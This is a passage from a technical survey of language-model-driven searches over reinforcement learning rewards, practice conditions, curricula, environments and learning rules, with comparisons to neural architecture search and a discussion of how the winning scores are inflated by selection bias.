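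These programs can be short. Park and colleagues print the engineered version for a robot hand, which scales the network's outputs to the range of each joint, averages them with the previous targets to smooth the motion, and then computes torques with the same kind of spring-like controller that a walking robot uses. A language model could propose other constants or a different controller in a few lines. The chosen controller may rule out movements that the task needs, because each controller allows only some of the torques that the motors could produce. The only result from these studies in which a search designed the actions alone is Eureka's score of 0.982 on ANYmal, a single robot for which engineers had already worked out the observations and reward.

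## Can practice conditions be searched, for robots and for language models?

After settling the observations, actions and reward, a designer must still choose the conditions in which the agent practises. Engineers who want a policy to work on a real robot usually rely on domain randomisation, which randomly varies friction and other physics, as Rudin and colleagues did for ANYmal. Difficulty also matters, because an agent learns little from obstacles it cannot get past or from terrain it already crosses easily. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to choose these conditions for robots, and more recently for language models in training.

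### Choosing the simulated physics for a real robot

Randomisation ranges are awkward to set by hand. If they are too narrow, the policy depends on quirks of the simulator. If they are too wide, the policy has to prepare for conditions it will never meet, and it may move violently or fail to learn at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to choose both the reward R and the randomisation T. The aim is

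max F_real(A(R, T)), over all R and T

where A trains a policy in simulation and F_real is its fitness score on the real robot. Measuring F_real takes time, and a bad policy can damage the robot, so DrEureka leaves the real robot until last:

1. Run Eureka's reward search in simulation, with an added instruction that asks GPT-4 for safe behaviour, such as smooth and stable movement.
2. Take the resulting policy and change one physical quantity at a time, trying values of very different sizes. Record the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
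3. Give GPT-4 these ranges and ask which quantities to randomise and how widely. Repeat this to get 16 independent answers.
4. Train new policies under each of the 16 answers, with the reward from step 1, and run them all on the real robot.

The safety instruction is there because a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors, so an ordinary search favours rewards without safety terms. An engineer could add a penalty afterwards, but too large a penalty makes the robot overcautious. Ma and colleagues expected GPT-4 to balance the terms better if it wrote them together.

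Step 2 requires only test runs, with no training. For a walking robot, it produced a friction range of 0 to 10, far wider than the 0.5 to 1.25 that Rudin and colleagues used. GPT-4 then narrowed the ranges by reasoning about the task. For example, it kept only the lower half of the bounciness range because the task involved no bouncing. Because step 2 varies one quantity at a time, it can miss combinations of conditions that make the policy fail, such as a slippery floor with a heavy load.

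The main test used a Unitree Go1, which had to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track.

| Reward and randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka's reward, no randomisation | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
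| DrEureka's reward, human-designed ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, full ranges from step 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4 not told the ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The table shows the separate effects of the method's two parts fairly well. Without randomisation, the robot could not walk when the safety instruction was left out, but walked at 1.21 metres per second when it was included. GPT-4's ranges then increased the speed more than the human-designed ranges did. Without the measurements from step 2, GPT-4 could not choose sensible ranges, and 15 of the 16 policies trained with the ranges it chose moved dangerously. This suggests that GPT-4 had not memorised the published ranges for this robot.

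The average of the 16 is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best only by running all 16 on the robot. Even this comparison gives DrEureka an advantage, because its policies learned to walk only at the tested speed, while the human-designed policy learned to walk at many speeds. The comparison does show that DrEureka's designs work on a real robot, which Ma and colleagues say is its main purpose.

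On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible without seeing it. The human-designed policy turned it about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged three quarters of a turn, and the best of them reached one and a half. In their introduction, Ma and colleagues describe the best result as nearly 300 percent more rotation, but it is 190 percent more, or nearly three times as much. DrEureka's policies held the cube for only about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed one held it for all 20.

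In a task with no existing design, the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, which the simulator could not model faithfully because the ball deforms. In the lab, loosely strapped to a central support, the robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

DrEureka cannot predict from simulation which of its 16 policies will work best. Practising on real robots avoids that problem, but someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a 2026 project that gives this work to coding agents, which also collect data and adjust the algorithms. Its eight robots reached success rates of up to 99 percent on difficult handling tasks.

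### Obstacle courses that change with the robot

Ranges of numbers cannot describe every kind of practice. An obstacle course has a layout, which is easier to write as a program. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, used this to train a Go1 in parkour. In their method, Eurekaverse, each course is a Python program that sets the height of every point on the ground and the positions of eight goals. The search works like this:

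1. GPT-4o sees one example and writes many courses. A check removes those with impossible heights.
2. Eight policies that can already walk train in parallel with PPO, each on its own set of courses.
3. Each policy runs on all the courses generated so far. The best one usually becomes the starting point for the next round, and sometimes the second best does.
4. GPT-4o receives the courses that trained the chosen policy, with statistics such as its success rate, and writes a variation on each. It does this separately for each of the eight new training runs.
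5. Training continues on the new courses, for five rounds in total.

This search differs from most of those described so far because it keeps a policy that has practised on a sequence of courses. Liang and colleagues trained another policy for just as long on the final courses alone, and it did worse, because those courses suited a robot that already had the earlier skills. Policies trained only on the initial courses, or on a varied set of courses that ignored the robot's progress, also did worse. So did a policy trained on ever harder courses that GPT-4o generated without being told how the policy was doing. That policy improved at first and then got worse.

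Liang and colleagues tested the policies on 20 simulated courses that GPT-4o had not seen. Across three seeds, Eurekaverse's policy reached nearly two more goals per course on average than a policy trained on human-designed courses, and it performed almost as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses. The policy trained on human-designed courses improved faster at first but then stalled, probably because those courses had few distinct layouts.

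On the real robot, Eurekaverse's policy jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. The policy trained on human-designed courses often triggered the motors' safety cut-out and damaged the robot on the ramp, so Liang and colleagues stopped those trials. The human-designed courses came from work with a robot whose motors were about 40 percent stronger, which may explain part of the difference.

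A full run of Eurekaverse took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and cost $15 in GPT-4o fees. Eurekaverse has no fixed fitness score because it evaluates policies on courses it generated itself. If GPT-4o had kept writing one kind of obstacle, the search would have selected policies that were good at that kind. In practice, the policies nearly always ranked in the same order on the generated courses as on the 20 test courses.

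### When the learner is a language model

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, the text so far is its observation, and each action adds a word or part of a word. For problems with a definite answer, a program called a checker can compare the model's answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage

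Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the checker's verdicts.

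The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal. With four answers per question, a question the model gets right half the time gives no signal in about 12 percent of groups, compared with 81 percent for a question it gets right 5 percent of the time. A designer can add rewards that distinguish between wrong answers, or choose questions closer to the model's ability.

### A reward search for school mathematics

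Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, took the first approach. Their learner was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and their questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Three fixed rewards check the format and the answer. The search looks for further rewards to add to them:

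1. Kimi K2, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, writes ten reward programs.
2. A check rejects programs that are unsafe or return the wrong kind of data.
3. GRPO trains a fresh copy of the small model for 500 steps with each new reward and the three fixed ones.
4. Each trained model answers the test questions, and Kimi K2 sees the ranked results before it writes ten more.

Five rounds produced 50 rewards in about 40 hours on one graphics processor. Ahmadi and colleagues then trained the model on combinations of them.

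| Rewards added to the three fixed ones | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 0.609 |
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 0.787 |
| Best combination of five | 66.0% | 0.795 |
| Five chosen at random | 2.4% | 0.047 |

Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards by F1 to balance correct answers against correct formatting, but this gives the same ranking as accuracy. They count each question once, as right, wrong or unreadable, so F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), which rises with a, the share of correct answers.

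The best single reward gives 3 points if the model's reasoning has at least three lines and fewer points if it has less, regardless of the answer. It can help because the fixed rewards already check the answer, and it can give different scores to two wrong answers. Some of the improvement was in formatting. When Ahmadi and colleagues accepted answers outside the required tags, a combination of three discovered rewards gained 9 percentage points, while the larger combinations gained only 1 or 2.

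The search ranked its candidates on the test questions, and the final results come from the same questions, so those results are somewhat too high. But chance variation in a test of this size is only about 1.3 percentage points, much too small to explain a gain of 22 points. The best combination averaged 64.6 percent over three training seeds, but the comparison without added rewards had only one run.

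It is less clear that the feedback between rounds helped. The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, and the median rose too. However, a few rewards failed badly, and one such failure among ten lowers a round's average by about 0.05, more than the whole rise. Ahmadi and colleagues cite the random combination as evidence that the feedback helped, but that combination included a reward that had scored 0.059 by itself. The combination's collapse shows that one bad reward can ruin training. A better test would have Kimi K2 write 50 rewards without seeing any results, as Jaswal and colleagues had Claude do for interfaces.

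### A model that sets its own exercises

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, kept the reward fixed and searched over the questions. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on puzzles in which several pieces must cross a grid to their goals without colliding or falling into holes. A piece sometimes has to wait for another to pass. The model writes out every piece's path, and a checker applies eight tests, such as whether each move is legal and each piece ends at its goal. A solution that fails any test receives no accuracy reward, and shorter valid solutions receive a higher reward.

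A program generates the puzzles from three settings for each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10:

- the share of the training puzzles that have this size
- the share of squares that are holes
- the share of puzzles in which some piece has to wait

Training has three rounds of 4,000 puzzles each, and the first round uses random settings. After each round, the partly trained model tries a fixed set of validation puzzles, reads a summary of its failures and writes the settings for the next round. It cannot change the reward or the test puzzles. All the training puzzles have two pieces, while those in the final test have three, four or five.

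| Valid solutions | 3 pieces | 4 pieces | 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Trained on one set of random settings | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B chose the settings | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Partly trained model chose the settings | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| Same, but also told the details of the algorithm | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The partly trained model chose better settings than the original model. The original at first limited training to grids up to 6×6. The partly trained model used every size but made only 5 percent of the puzzles 10×10, the hardest size. It later cut that to 3 percent and moved some of the practice to 7×7. This fits how GRPO works, since a model trained with it learns little from puzzles it almost always fails.

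The model needed the right information to do this. Chen and colleagues tried six prompts, and the one with only a breakdown of failures by type and grid size did worst. Given only that breakdown, the model changed nearly all the settings, including ones that were working. General guidelines and a history of earlier settings helped, but when the history included the random starting settings, the model stayed close to them. Adding the model's own explanation of its last choice made results worse because the model relied on it over new evidence. The best prompt left out the starting settings and the explanation, and added the current round and the length of training. Details of the algorithm and reward distracted the model, and the settings it chose did worse than random ones.

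The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Whether the method beat random settings depended on what the prompt contained, and Chen and colleagues chose the prompt using results on the final test puzzles. They report one result per version, without repeated training runs. The gain with three pieces is large, but with five pieces it is about 32 more puzzles out of 900.

Chen and colleagues also write that their small model outperformed carefully designed curricula and much larger models at designing practice. In their results tables, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and other large models solve the puzzles themselves instead of choosing settings for Qwen3-4B, and no human-designed curriculum is included, so neither comparison is tested.

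### Generating the environment itself

Chen and colleagues wrote their puzzle generator by hand, and the model could only adjust its settings. Language models that work as agents also need to practise on websites, software projects and other systems where they take many steps. Writing a realistic copy of each system by hand is slow, and practising on the real one can be expensive or dangerous. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for generating these environments automatically and divides the methods into two groups.

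Symbolic methods produce an environment as code or other explicit rules, with criteria that a program can check. For example, if the task is to book a table for four at a simulated restaurant, the checker can look for the right entry in the environment's bookings database rather than rely on the agent's own report. Neural methods train a network to predict what the agent will see next, as images, text or an internal representation. The network can cover situations that nobody programmed, but it is less reliable than explicit rules.

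Li and colleagues judge generated environments by their correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. They find established ways to test correctness but little research on the other three. This gap is serious for training because an agent can practise on thousands of correct tasks that are all alike.

*Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows how a model can write an environment as code. The agent receives a video of a robot doing a task, a physics simulator and some general tools. It then works as follows:

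1. Examine the video to work out which objects are present, how they behave and how the robot moves.
2. Write a program with two parts, one that builds the scene and one that controls the robot.
3. Run the program and compare the result with the video.
4. Revise both parts and run the program again.

When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs the final program unchanged. The reconstruction counts as correct if the simulated robot completes the task shown in the video.

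A training environment must meet a much stricter requirement than this. The test follows one sequence of actions, while a reinforcement learning agent tries many others, including ones that exploit mistakes in the physics. The coding agent writes both the scene and the robot's movements, so it could pass the test with a cup that is far too light, as long as the robot picks it up. Randomising the cup's weight would help only if the range included the true value.

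Some researchers use such simulations to write robot programs directly, without designing a reward. *AI Agents Let Robots Quickly Master New Skills* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) describes work from Berkeley in which OpenAI's Astra model built a simulation from a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model then wrote and tested a control program that worked on a real robot. The program follows the design in *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which connects separate skills, such as finding an object and planning a grasp, into a graph. In one trial, the robot misjudged the bar's weight and knocked it over. The researchers gave the model a video of the failure, and it corrected both the simulation and the program.

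## How does this search compare with neural architecture search?

Neural architecture search automates the design of a neural network's layout, including how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Like formulation search, it has an inner loop that trains a candidate and an outer loop that chooses the next one. In 2019, researchers found that several elaborate architecture searches did little better than random choice, and the same may be true of a search over rewards.

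### Searching for a network's layout

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, set off much of this research. They worked at Google on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their search repeats these steps:

1. A small neural network, the controller, writes the description of an image classifier one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters from four options each, and decides which earlier layers feed into it.
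2. The classifier trains for 50 passes over 45,000 images.
3. The controller receives a reward based on the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 other images.
4. If the classifier did better than the recent average, the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again.

The outer loop is a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are design choices. The filter options alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or more than 10²⁷ versions of a 15-layer network. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best design had an error rate of 4.47 percent, which fell to 3.65 percent when they added 40 filters to every layer by hand. A similar hand-designed network had an error rate of 3.74 percent, or 3.46 percent with an extra parameter-saving technique.

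*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search into three parts. Each has a counterpart in formulation search.

| Part | Architecture search | Formulation search |
|---|---|---|
| Space of designs | Layer types, sizes and connections, usually from a fixed menu | Reward weights, or any reward or observation program a language model can write |
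| Search strategy | A trained controller, evolution, gradients or random choice | A language model, evolution, gradients or Bayesian optimisation |
| Estimate of quality | Accuracy after full or shortened training, or with borrowed weights | Fitness score after full or shortened training, or a check on recorded behaviour |

### One loss for every candidate

All of Zoph and Le's classifiers learned from the same images and minimised the same loss, a measure of a network's mistakes, so a classifier with 4 percent error is better at the task than one with 5 percent. Candidate rewards lack this common scale because each one changes what the inner loop maximises.

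Suppose one reward gives a walking robot 1 point per metre and another gives 10. An ideal learner would reach the same policy under either, but a 20-metre walk would have a return of 20 under the first and 200 under the second. A fitness score measured in metres would rate both rewards equally.

Real learning algorithms complicate this a little. SAC adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the size of the reward determines how much that bonus matters. If the bonus has a fixed weight of 1 and the agent makes a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, SAC's best policy takes the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent. Multiplying the reward by ten raises this to more than 99.99 percent. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) search for the reward's scale when they train simulated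 walking robots with SAC. The fitness score, unlike the return, can then show whether a change of scale helped.

The choice of reward also affects the training data, because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own experience. An image classifier trains on the same photographs whatever its architecture. If a poor reward teaches a robot to stand still, the robot will mostly collect data from standing still and may not get the experience it needs to improve.

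### Shortcuts that both fields use

Very few laboratories had the computing resources to train 12,800 networks, so researchers looked for ways to rate an architecture with less computation. Li and Talwalkar estimated the processor time per architecture for classifying images in CIFAR-10 and for predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a collection of English text.

| How the search rates an architecture | Text | Images |
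|---|---|---|
| Full training | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Stopping weak candidates early | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Shared weights | 0.2 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

Weight sharing uses one large network that contains every candidate architecture as a part. In Li and Talwalkar's version, each training step switches on one randomly chosen architecture and updates only the weights it uses. Afterwards, the search can test thousands of architectures with these weights and train only the most promising from scratch.

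In reward search, the nearest equivalent to weight sharing is a warm start from an earlier policy. This is easier in one way, because changing the reward doesn't change the network's shape, so the old weights fit exactly. But the old policy's weights were trained on a different reward, whereas the shared weights in an architecture search are always trained for the same task. Architecture searches also normally retrain the winner from scratch, and a reward search skips this test if it returns its warm-started policy. When the search changes the number of inputs in the observations, the old weights no longer fit, because a network built for 48 inputs cannot accept 102.

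Early stopping carries over more directly. Li and Talwalkar gave each random architecture one pass over the data, trained the best quarter four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 passes. ORSO similarly gives promising rewards more training. Both depend on early results predicting later ones, and the evidence for that is mixed even with a fixed loss. In one check on four architectures, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest after 600. But *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), which searched for networks that label every part of an image, found that 40 architectures ranked in roughly the same order after longer training. Rewards are probably harder to rank early, because a robot's success rate can stay at zero for most of training, while a classifier's accuracy usually starts rising at once.

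Some architecture searches train a separate model to predict a new design's accuracy from the results of earlier designs. In RF-Agent, the language model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level policy plays a similar role. CARD and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead check whether a reward ranks recorded behaviour correctly. This is possible without any training because a reward function can score behaviour from any source, whereas an untrained architecture can't be tested this way. Unlike an accuracy predictor, though, the ranking check doesn't estimate the result that the designer cares about, since a reward can rank every recording correctly and still be impossible to learn from.

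### What random search showed in 2019

Many architecture-search papers had compared their methods with random search on unequal terms. Li and Talwalkar point out that ENAS, a leading method, had been compared with a single random architecture, and DARTS with 8 on the text task and 24 on the image task. In about the same computing time as DARTS, random search with early stopping could try more than 300 architectures on the text task and more than 700 on the image task. The text scores below are perplexities, roughly the number of words the model is still choosing between, so lower is better in both columns.

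| Method | Text (perplexity) | Images (error) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, as tested by the designers of DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Most of the gap between random search and the specialised methods disappeared once random search had a fair budget, but the results do not show that random search was better. Li and Talwalkar say that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both tasks, but on images this relies on their best seed (2.85 percent error). Random search with shared weights also varied between runs. A second search on the text task gave 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six searches on images averaged 2.92 percent error, which was worse than DARTS.

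Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set a lower bar. They compared eight search methods with architectures drawn at random from the same menus, without picking the best of them. For each method and each of five image collections, they trained eight searched and eight random architectures in the same way and calculated

relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

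The results ranged from −3.44 to 2.87 percent. The searched architectures did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only one method did better than random on all five datasets.

The main reason was that the menus contained few bad designs. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the menu that DARTS uses, and all of them classified between 96.2 and 97.6 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changes to the training procedure, such as altering the images or training for longer, changed accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Much of the credit therefore belonged to the people who designed the menu and the training procedure. Differences between architectures were also small compared with the random variation between training runs. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures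 twice with different seeds, only about three quarters of the pairs of architectures kept the same order.

Random choice does not always do this well. Zoph and Le's controller beat random search on the text task, in a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested progressively larger and harder spaces in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* and found substantial gains over random search on some large, realistic tasks. A search method's advantage over random choice seems to depend on how many poor designs the space contains.

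By that standard, a search has much to gain when a language model writes the rewards and observations, because their quality varies widely. The equivalent of random search here is to ask the language model for many independent designs and keep the best. Jaswal and colleagues' search clearly beat this, but in *A Bird's-Eye View*, spreading Eureka's candidates over several rounds clearly helped on only a minority of the tasks. The evidence therefore supports testing many candidates more strongly than it supports the search strategy.

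### Where formulation search fits in automated reinforcement learning

In their 2022 survey, Parker-Holder and colleagues group architecture search and formulation search under automated reinforcement learning, along with any other method that automates part of training, from a single setting to a whole algorithm. One of their examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which its developers improved considerably by tuning its settings with Bayesian optimisation.

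| What the search changes | Example of a choice | What can rank the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate | The task's own reward |
| Architecture | Number of layers | The task's own reward |
| Update rule | How a batch of experience changes the policy | The task's own reward, usually over several tasks |
| Task design | Observations, actions, reward, practice conditions | A fitness score that stays the same for every candidate |

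The boundaries are not strict. The discount factor γ is part of the mathematical definition of the task, but engineers usually tune it with the hyperparameters. A search over γ has the same problem as a search over rewards, because the score can change while the behaviour stays the same. An endless reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that researchers usually evaluate policies without discounting, which avoids the problem.

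*Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) arranges the field by the order in which a designer makes choices. The overview has since been expanded to include language models. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. The designer first decides how to represent the map and the places already visited, then chooses a learning algorithm, and finally sets its hyperparameters. This order is convenient, but it can hide that a good choice at one stage depends on the others.

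### Tuning rewards and hyperparameters together

Faust and colleagues had compared reward tuning with hyperparameter tuning, but Dierkes and colleagues combined the two in 2024. They first mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact when PPO is trained on Lunar Lander. For each pairing of one hyperparameter with one reward weight, they tested 100 values of each and trained all 10,000 combinations with ten seeds per combination. The best weight for getting closer to the landing pad varied greatly with the hyperparameters, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed and was mostly near zero.

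They then searched for good settings on four tasks. The fitness score was landing time in Lunar Lander, distance travelled for Ant and Humanoid, and the amount of dirt removed in Wipe, where a robot arm cleans a table. The search method, DEHB, evolves new settings from good earlier ones and starts with short training runs. Every search had the same budget, equivalent to 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. Dierkes and colleagues ran each search five times and trained ten new policies with the best settings from each search. The table gives the median scores, where lower is better for Lunar Lander and higher is better for the rest.

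| Task and algorithm | Reward weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both | Both, but with random reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 287 | 265 | 234 | 262 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 175 | 194 | 177 | 171 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 | 8,013 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 | 8,064 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 | 5,112 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 | 5,913 |
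| Wipe, SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 | 134 |

Tuning both helped most on Humanoid, the hardest of the walking tasks, and never fell far behind the better of the two separate searches. As with observations and rewards, this favours a joint search when the designer does not know which part needs more work. Searching the larger space took little extra compute. In most of the SAC experiments, the joint search caught up with the best separate search after about a third of its budget.

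The last column roughly tests whether the 2019 lesson applies to rewards. In those searches, DEHB chose the hyperparameters but drew the reward weights at random, and the search kept the best combination it found. Results were only 2 percent worse on Humanoid with SAC and 6 percent worse with PPO, and they were slightly better on Lunar Lander with SAC. The explanation may be the same as for architectures. People had already written the reward terms, and each weight could vary only within a range based on its usual value, so the space probably contained many acceptable rewards.

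Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of a policy's scores from their average, to favour consistent policies. On Humanoid with SAC, this cut the typical variation between episodes from 12 percent of the average to 1 percent, and the average rose slightly to 6,103.

### Searching for the learning rule

A search can also leave the task alone and change how the agent learns from it. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether a program could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions, which predict future reward. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team published a much larger search in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, replace the usual hand-written loss with a neural network, the meta-network, and improve it as follows:

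1. Many agents play different games. Each agent outputs its policy and some extra predictions that have no meaning at first.
2. The meta-network takes in these outputs and the rewards, and computes the loss that each agent minimises.
3. The search measures how well the updated agents perform and calculates how a different meta-network would have changed that.
4. It adjusts the meta-network and repeats the process.

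Step 3 follows the same chain of effects as Zheng and colleagues' learned bonus, which changes a policy's updates and so its later performance. But here the games' own rewards stay fixed, so the search can use them to judge every rule. The rule it finds can also train agents on new tasks. Oh and colleagues found one rule using 57 Atari games and another using 103 environments, then tested both on games that neither search had used, such as NetHack and Sokoban. The rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and improved as the search included more environments. The extra predictions had come to reflect upcoming events such as large rewards. A reward for opening a drawer is useful only for that task, so the search for it has to be worth the effort for that task alone, while a learning rule can be reused on many tasks.

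Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, extend REvolve from rewards to whole learning rules, written as code. They forbid the language model to use several standard mechanisms, including value estimates that build on other estimates, to see whether it can produce something different. Most new candidates come from rewriting one complete component of a rule, because small edits tended to break it. The rest combine two parent rules, preferably ones whose code differs. Each candidate trains on five tasks with five seeds. One generation takes about 30 hours on four data-centre GPUs, so ten generations take 12 to 13 days.

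Rules written by GPT-5.2 reached fitness scores of 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Sygkounas and colleagues then tuned the numbers inside the two best rules and tested both rules on ten tasks, five of them new. The table compares one of these rules with PPO and SAC. This rule learns to predict the environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to copy the plans. Higher values are better throughout.

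| Task | Evolved rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −106 | −128 | – |
| Acrobot | −91 | −64 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | 1,579 | 4,989 |
| Swimmer | 248 | 95 | 88 |
| Walker2d | 1,604 | 3,163 | 4,595 |

Across the ten tasks, this rule beat PPO on four, lost on four and tied on two. SAC applies to six of the tasks and did better than the rule on four of them. The scores come from the peak of each training run, and performance often dropped afterwards, so they reflect the rules' potential more than their reliability. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are new combinations of existing mechanisms.

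Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers have rarely compared different ways of discovering learning algorithms. It is therefore unclear whether a language model that writes rules as code or a network trained by gradients makes better use of the same computing budget.

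## How are the results validated?

A search returns the candidate with the highest fitness score, but that score is usually too high because a candidate can win partly by luck. Researchers therefore need further tests to measure how good the winning design is and to compare search methods.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search tries 30 equally good candidates. Each would lead to success in 50 percent of attempts over many training runs, but the search measures each one with a typical error of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 30 scores would be about 70 percent on average, but new policies trained with the winner would succeed only about 50 percent of the time. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

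Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the more realistic case in which some candidates are better than others. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by an average of

κe² / √(s² + e²)

where κ grows with the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.04 for 30. In the example above, s is 0 and e is 10, which gives an excess of about 20 points. If s is also 10, the winner scores about 79 percent on average and its true success rate is about 64 percent. Picking the top scorer was still worthwhile, because 64 percent is better than the average candidate's 50, but half of the apparent gain was luck.

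Averaging over several seeds reduces the error. If a single training run has an error of 10 points, the average of three runs has an error of 5.8 points, and the average of ten has an error of 3.2 points. The best of 30 equally good candidates would then score about 62 percent with three runs each or 56 percent with ten, instead of 70 percent with one.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in a related kind of search, in which small language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not produce better final instructions. Measuring the gain again on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by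 about six points.

### LIMEN's scores before and after retraining

LIMEN, which searches jointly over observations and rewards, scored each candidate interface with three random seeds. Jaswal and colleagues then trained ten new policies with each winning interface.

| Task | Score in the search | Score with ten new seeds | Training steps, search and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 97% | 99% | 2 million, 4 million |
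| Hard | 76% | 85% | 5 million, 6 million |
| Panda | 67% | 45% | 15 million, 15 million |
| Go1 | 55% | 48% | 25 million, 25 million |

Both scores fell on the two robot tasks, where training length stayed the same. Panda's 22-point drop is about what the formula predicts for 30 equally good candidates, each with an 11-point error. On the grid tasks, the new policies trained for longer, which may have hidden a similar drop. Even several new seeds leave some uncertainty. In the tests of harder conditions, five other policies trained with the Panda interface under the original conditions averaged 54 percent.

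As with a warm start, this matters mainly to someone who wants to reuse the interface, because a policy can be good even if it was found by luck.

### Repeating the whole search

Measuring how much the results depend on which designs the language model happened to write requires repeating the whole search, not just training with new seeds. Jaswal and colleagues ran five searches for each grid task. The best interfaces scored 97 to 100 percent on Easy and 87 to 100 percent on Medium. On Hard, two searches reached 76 and 69 percent, and the other three stayed below 10 percent.

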